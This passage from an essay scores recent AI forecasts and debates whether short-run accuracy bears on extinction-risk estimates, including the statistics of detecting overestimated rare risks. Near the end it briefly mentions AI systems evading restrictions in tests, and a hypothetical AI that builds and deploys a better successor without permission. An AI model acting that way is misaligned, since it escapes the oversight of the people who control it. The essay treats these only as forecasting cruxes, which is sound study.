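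Other errors were smaller. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd counts *AI 2027*, the scenario that Recht called a design document, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

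Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he reports his own misses in detail, and the institute's separate scoring of older forecasts ranked superforecasters and experts in the same order. Most forecasters were also right on one important point, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

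These results suggest that some of the reference classes are poor guides to capability. A forecaster who remembered Herbert Simon's failed 1965 prediction would have moved the experts' dates later, but the experts' recent dates were already too late. Someone who treated AI like hydrogen or household robots would have made the same mistake. Extending a measured trend worked better if the forecaster used the faster trend that began in 2024. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he put them halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. So forecasters who extended a trend still had to choose which past data to use, and the better choice became obvious only later.

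Earlier general-purpose technologies have so far been a fair guide to how AI transforms the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity implies that capabilities can improve quickly while the economy takes years to respond, and that is roughly what has happened. But the test has been short, and their critics also expected the economy to look fairly normal at this stage.

### Why better forecasts of capability don't settle catastrophe

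None of the scored questions was about AI escaping control or killing anyone. A high score on FrontierMath is about equally likely whether advanced AI will be safe or dangerous, so it is almost no evidence for or against the last step of the argument.

As a more direct check, the institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. If the best short-run forecasters had all been worried about extinction, or all unworried, that would have been some reason to side with them. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But with 38 questions, few of them about AI, the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship.

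Still, the surprises in capability should affect sceptics whose main objection is timing. Several sceptics in the 2023 study argued mainly that 2100 was too soon, and one said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd or 23rd century. The median sceptic gave a 7.6% chance of a bad outcome (a category broader than extinction) before 2100 and a 12% chance of one in the following century. If AI is now developing so fast that the later century's dangers would arrive in this one, a sceptic who changed nothing else would have to move much of that 12% forward, which could bring the figure for this century close to 20%. A sceptic whose main reason is that killing everybody is very hard, or that AI has no motive to do it, has much less to revise.

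### How many forecasts it takes to expose a mistake

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that longer track records won't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. Suppose forecasters F and G predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Filling in the steps of their calculation gives the following.

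1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. On those events, F's score is better by about 0.0025 on average.
3. Over all events, F's advantage is 1% of that, or 0.000025.
4. Scores vary a great deal by luck. With a variance of about 0.1, the difference between the two averages after N forecasts has a standard error of √(0.1/N).
5. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the advantage must be about 1.6 times the standard error, which takes roughly 400 million forecasts.

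Narayanan and Kapoor, ignoring constants, say it takes on the order of a hundred million. With the Brier score, F's advantage is even smaller, and the number rises to about a trillion. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

That is too strong. The number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference on rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and the same calculation gives about 110,000 forecasts. If they answer only questions with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 forecasts are enough, which would be a large but feasible tournament. About five of those events would happen, while G's forecasts imply eleven.

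The method fails for AI because the 1,100 rare events would have to be relevantly similar to human extinction. A forecaster who exaggerates the risk of coups or bank failures may not exaggerate the risk from AI, so choosing the questions raises the reference class problem again. Testing smaller probabilities also takes far more cases. Rejecting a claimed risk of 1% at the usual standard of statistical significance takes about 300 non-events in a row, and rejecting one of 0.01% takes about 30,000. If the questions concerned the survival of civilisation, the dispute about AI would be settled before that many had resolved.

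Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring incentives bias forecasts upward. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who overestimates a rare event is penalized very little. They argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore report the high end of their range. However, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of that range. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%. That is also the right number for calculating expected harm, and it looks inflated only to someone who wanted the typical value.

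Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster's good record is evidence that they will do well again, provided the milestone is meaningful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that number because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing such exams showed little about whether AI could replace workers.

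### What both sides said would move them

Besides METR's finding, the sceptics and the worried participants agreed on two bad signs. One was a hundredfold fall within a month in the computation needed to match the best AI performance in a major field, which both groups took as a sign that AI was improving itself. The other was an AI that, without being asked, writes a new AI better than itself at writing AI software and deploys it without permission.

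Events since 2023 have come close to meeting some of these conditions, but have not clearly met them. AI systems have evaded restrictions in tests, but METR's question requires an AI to show three abilities together outside a test. METR has also found that AI now does enough research at Anthropic to speed up progress there, but people asked it to do that work.

The clearest change has been in mathematics. On a question about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic gave 20% and the median worried participant 10%. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Neither group had expected this to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate would have been 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the worried group's would have been slightly lower if it happened, at 20% instead of 23.75%.

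However, people may not know what will change their minds. Worried participants estimated how likely existential catastrophe would be after two AI disasters with rising death tolls. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour on a version of it. They also said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but within weeks three of them lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention.

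The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The sceptics' most informative question, whether superforecasters will have raised their median estimate of extinction risk to 5%, also resolves in 2030.
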